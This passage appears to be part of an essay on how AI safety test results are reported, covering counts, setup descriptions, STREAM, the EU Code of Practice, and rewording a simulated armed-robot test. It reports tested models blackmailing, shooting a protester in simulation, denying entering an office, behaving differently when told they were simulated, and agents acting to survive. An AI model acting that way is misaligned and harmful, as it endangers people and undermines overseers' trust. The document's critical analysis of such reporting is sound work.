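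METR had drawn the same distinction about an earlier, different rating. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from concluding that the claim was false.

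These ratings need numbers more than most statements do, because readers don't share an idea of what a low risk of catastrophe is. A reader used to the American intelligence agencies' scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, would find a "very low" risk of catastrophe alarming, while one who thinks of plane crashes might take the same words to mean one in several million.

### Conventions that could help, and what they cost

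The easiest convention is to name the kind of claim. A writer can call a result a possibility claim, a test rate, a real-world rate or an expert's estimate, in those words or plainer ones. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tells policymakers that experiments of this sort are "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". A label that short will fit almost anywhere. But readers can't learn from a label how likely the harm is, and people with a reason to ignore it will do so, as they did with Team B. A company could also use the label "only a stress test" to dismiss a failure it ought to fix.

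A writer can also describe the setup before giving the percentage. This matters for reports on RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the researchers put three AI models in control of real robot arms and repeatedly asked them to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials.

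The title of Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026), a news story on Tom's Hardware, doesn't mention that anyone had asked for the harm, though the story's summary line does. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, writes that the models "prefer to execute dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time", but obeying an instruction isn't evidence of a preference. The 97% also can't be the rate for the whole test, because 22 refusals in 300 trials leave at most 278 attempts, or about 93%. Popular AI's title begins by stating that people told the robot arms to do these things, which shows that a headline has room for the setup.

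The description of the setup should include the search effort, meaning how many scenarios the testers tried, how often they rewrote the prompts and which models they used in the process. If Anthropic had published a count for its blackmail prompts, nobody would have had to rely on David Sacks's unsourced figure. Testers would need to keep records, because those who improvise may not know how many versions they tried. Publishing exact prompts can also help attackers, and a long description delays the result that most readers came for.

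Counts are less likely to be misread than bare percentages. A reader who sees "21 of 30" is likely to wonder what the 30 were, whereas "70%" can be taken as a share of anything. The count also shows how small the sample was. Counts don't always prevent the misreading, though. Anthropic's 96 runs out of 100 became "96%" almost everywhere, and a count out of 100 is particularly easy to convert. Counts also make tests of different sizes harder to compare, so researchers will usually want to give the percentage and its range as well.

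The most useful number to report is how often the setup occurs in real use, but developers seldom know it. They can write "we don't know how often this situation arises", which at least keeps readers from assuming a value without noticing. Headline writers can raise the same doubt. In its headline for *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Live Science also asks whether the agents would do the same in the real world. The question gives readers a reason not to assume the answer is yes, but it leaves out that the experiment couldn't settle it.

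Readers can also misread a statement that the rate is unknown. Some will take "unknown" to mean "probably common", and others "probably negligible". A company may be tempted to write "very rare" instead, as Anthropic did when it called the probability of the blackmail test's consequences very low without a measurement. If the company has any evidence, such as a search of past sessions that found no similar situation, it can give an upper limit on the rate.

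Reporting a second condition beside the headline result shows readers that the rate depends on the setup. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. In the written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The researchers explain that the models often misunderstood their surroundings, which makes some of this behaviour look more like error than malice.

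The written hypotheticals show that good answers on paper don't guarantee good behaviour in a robot, but they don't indicate how often a household robot would hand a child a knife. A realistic condition without the temptations or hazards would be more informative about that rate. Neither replaces a control that removes the suspected cause, such as the version of the blackmail test with no threat and no goal conflict. Extra conditions require more runs, and a company that wants to look safe can put a mild one at the top of its chart.

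Writers who give a likelihood should state their confidence in it separately, ideally in the next sentence. METR's October review shows the benefit of this and also the drawback, which is that people can quote either statement without the other. A writer can reduce this problem by explaining what the low confidence means, for example, "Our best guess is that the risk is low, but if it were higher, these tests might not show it".

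The last convention is to state the main limitation in the same sentence or figure as the number. Bhamidipaty and colleagues come close. Right after the counts of knives and denials, they explain that the experiments "aren't reflective of real-world rates" because they are designed to bring out failures. But someone could still quote the sentence about the toddler without that explanation. In its summer 2026 report, Anthropic includes the limitation in the main claim, which is about what the company finds when "under controlled conditions, we actively look for" misalignment.

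For a chart, the limit belongs in the title or axis label, because people share charts as images without the caption. The label "Blackmail rate in a scenario revised to produce blackmail" is clumsy, but it stays visible in a screenshot. A sentence becomes unreadable with more than one or two limits, so the writer has to choose. The most important limit of a test built to find harm is usually that nobody knows how often the situation occurs. For a reassuring result, it may be that the model suspected a test or that there were only 20 runs.

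### What existing rules require

STREAM is the closest thing to a reporting standard for such tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It applies to the reports that AI companies publish with new models. For now, it covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks or questions) that test whether a model could help someone with chemical or biological weapons.

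The STREAM checklist includes several of the conventions above. Companies following it should name the threat model behind a test and give an example question and answer. They should also report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. If an AI model did the grading, they should state whether they compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.

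Two items address interpretation. Companies should state in advance what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. Suppose a company decides before testing that a score below 40% rules out a dangerous ability, and the model scores 55%. The company then can't easily describe 55% as reassuring. It has failed to rule the ability out, but it hasn't shown that the model has it.

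The checklist has no item on how often the tested situation occurs in real use. That suits its purpose, because a company testing whether a model can help with a nerve agent wants to know what the model can do at its best. The omission would matter more for a test of blackmail or sabotage. The checklist also doesn't cover where a report should state its limitations, so a company could satisfy every item and still put them on page 90.

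McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard, STREAM, assesses the quality of reporting, not of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. To address the worry that openness helps attackers, they propose that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three companies' reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. One aim was to find out which recommendations companies would find hard to follow.

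Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each of the largest risks. They may give the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings for likelihood and impact such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages and amounts of damage.

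Under the Code, testing a model is only one source for the risk estimate. Companies must also draw on information that doesn't depend on the model, describe how the harm could come about, and monitor the model after release. A company that copied a red-team percentage into its estimate would have skipped most of what the Code requires. Companies must also report their uncertainties and their assumptions about how people will use the model, which is the closest the Code comes to requiring an estimate of how often a test's setup occurs in real use.

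The Code still allows a company to describe a risk with only a word, such as "moderate", which may mean different things at different companies. Its detailed reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. That should reduce misreading by the officials who see the full version, but it does little for journalists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the Code's vocabulary. It has separate steps for identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable, then sorts four kinds of risk, including hacking and loss of control, into tiers.

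OpenAI has also adopted rules for reporting misalignment incidents. After reports of its agents misbehaving on the public internet, it wrote that it was "past time" for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The distinction is useful because a test can estimate a property over many runs, while an incident is a single event. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose such cases.

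Alongside the framework, OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months, which Fried and Sabin (2026) covered for Axios in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. As with the incidents collected from X, a rate can't be calculated from the number of reports alone, and OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. If the framework works well, the number of reports may rise while the models improve, and a headline writer could easily present that rise as a deterioration. It would help to give the number of sessions searched beside the number of cases, as Anthropic did with its four cases in about 481 million transcripts.

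A company can also stop disclosing at any time. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should extend existing laws to cover incidents at any company. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about agents that took over a German wiki. Compulsory reporting would make the count of incidents more complete, but the count would still lack a denominator unless the law required companies to report one.

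### Evidence from climate reports and health news

The best evidence for putting numbers beside words comes from David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009). They gave people sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns fixed ranges to its probability words. "Very likely", for instance, meant a chance of more than 90%. Readers generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations also varied a good deal, partly with their political outlook and their beliefs about climate change.

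When the researchers printed the probability range next to the word in each sentence, readers' interpretations moved closer to the panel's meaning and to each other, whatever their views. Budescu and colleagues later found a similar benefit in samples from 24 countries. These results suggest that a company should print the number every time it uses the word, rather than define "low" once in an appendix. They also suggest that readers may take "very low risk" to mean a higher probability than the company intends.

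Putting a number beside a word like "possible" only helps when the writer has an estimate of likelihood. The climate panel had judged how likely each statement was and needed to convey that judgement. A tester who has found a failure in one setup has no such estimate for everyday use, so adding a number would create the misreading that the convention is supposed to prevent.

Research on press releases bears more directly on how a study's limits get lost. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original studies and with 668 news stories. When a press release made a claim about people that went beyond what a study of animals or cells could support, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the press release made no such claim.

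Generalising from a simulated office to everyday use is a mistake similar to generalising from laboratory mice to people. The comparison supports holding AI companies partly responsible for what reporters write, but it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because press officers and journalists may each be inclined to overstate the same studies.

Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. They asked for some releases to match their claims to the strength of the evidence, some to state whether the study could show cause and effect, and some to do both. The rest went out unaltered. The team examined 2,257 news stories.

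| What the researchers compared | Releases with the careful wording | Releases without it |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that fitted the evidence, by assigned group | 56% | 52% |
| News headlines that fitted the evidence, by actual wording | 60% | 32% |
| News stories with a caveat about cause, by assigned group | 15% | 10% |
| News stories with a caveat about cause, by actual wording | 20% | 0% |

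The differences between the assigned groups are small. Press offices didn't always use the wording they were asked for, and some releases in the comparison group were careful anyway. Sorting the releases by the wording they actually used gives much larger differences, but the groups are then no longer random, since cautious press officers may also write about different studies or deal with different reporters.

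In the last row, journalists almost never added a caveat that the press release lacked, and even when the release had one, they left it out of about four in five stories. This is a reason for AI companies to build the limit into the claim itself, because a reporter can easily drop a separate warning but would have to rewrite the sentence to remove the limit.

Companies can probably word their releases carefully without losing attention. In the trial, releases with matched claims got about as much coverage as the others. In separate experiments, Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in news stories made readers more cautious about the findings without making the stories less interesting.

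These findings about health news may not fully apply to AI news. The caveats in these studies were mostly about correlation and causation, which many science reporters know about, but few reporters have learned to ask how often a test situation occurs in practice. AI results also spread through blog posts, charts and social media, often without going through a press office. And a machine that blackmails or shoots people is more frightening than a finding about diet, so probability neglect could weaken a caveat that works well in a health story.

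Researchers could test the conventions on AI results fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same report, then asking how often they think the behaviour happens in ordinary use and whether the report gives enough information to tell. A good version would lead more people to say that the report doesn't give enough information. It should also leave them willing to support a sensible precaution, because ignoring the result would be an error too. In a second stage, researchers could ask participants to summarise the report for someone else and check which of its stated limits the summaries include.

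### Rewriting the robot test

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a test in which AI models controlled a simulated delivery robot. At each step, the model received an image from the robot's camera and chose what to do. Its only task was to deliver a package, but its tools included a gun. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery.

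In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. This is less troubling than the other result, since some people would defend using force to stop a beating. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

The news spread within days, and the versions differ in what they keep.

| Version | What it keeps | What it changes or leaves out |
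|---|---|---|
| Kezin and colleagues' opening summary | Model names, counts, both scenes | Mentions the simulation only later, in the description of the method |
| Tom's Hardware headline | Count, simulation, the models that didn't shoot | Doesn't name GPT-5.6, and writes of "AI delivery robots" in general |
| RT en Español's own summary | Counts, simulation, both scenes | Doesn't name the models |
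| A social media post that RT en Español reproduces | Model names, counts | Turns one model's behaviour into a rule about ChatGPT, and lists Gemini's result as though it came from the same scene |

The headline of Tyson (2026), *AI delivery robots with guns shoot a door-blocking protester*, is in one respect more careful than the researchers' own summary, which begins, "Some frontier models shoot people when they control a robot with a gun". A reader who stopped at that sentence could think that the robots were real. Tom's Hardware had also published the RoboHarm headline about robot arms, so the same outlet can keep a condition in one story and omit it in another.

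RT en Español's *¿Qué podría salir mal?* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, puts a fair summary directly above a post that begins "ChatGPT only kills when nobody's watching". The post's writer adds that GPT-5.6 shot the protester in only 1 of 30 runs when told that it was in a simulation. If that figure is right, reports should include it with the headline result, because one sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated the behaviour. But knowing that a scene is simulated is different from knowing that someone is watching. The test also involved no trading, so it doesn't support the post's conclusion about "the AI running your trading bot".

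The conventions lead to different wording for different readers.

| For | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A headline | In a simulation, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked its delivery robot in 21 of 30 runs; three other models never fired |
| An abstract | In a simulated scene that we designed, GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot and shot a protester blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs (95% interval 52% to 83%), which shows that it can do this unprompted but not how often it would in real use |
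| Legislators | In a simulation, an AI model repeatedly shot a person who was blocking its way, although nobody had told it to; no one knows how often a real robot would do this, but makers should have to show what prevents it |

The headline starts with the simulation, so an editor who shortens it from the end will cut the comparison with other models first. Without that comparison, readers might think that every model behaves this way, but losing the word "simulation" would be worse. The headline has no room to mention that the real-world rate is unknown, so the first sentence of the article should include this.

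The abstract gives the range because 30 runs leave a lot of uncertainty even about this one scene. The models that never fired might also do so in further runs. If each had 30 runs of the scene, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on its rate of firing. If the researchers tried other scenes before settling on this one, or adjusted it to produce a shooting, the abstract should say so.

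The line for legislators deliberately leaves out the count. The decision to require a physical lock on dangerous equipment doesn't depend on whether the model fires in half or four-fifths of runs of an invented scene, and a percentage would probably be the only part anyone repeated. "Repeatedly" is vague, though, so a witness should have the count ready. If a legislator asks how likely this is to happen, as Neal Dunn asked about his computer, the witness should say that the test can't answer that. Almost no delivery robots carry guns, so this exact scene must be extremely rare. But a robot as strong as a forklift could face a similar choice when someone stands in its way, and nobody has measured how often that will happen either.
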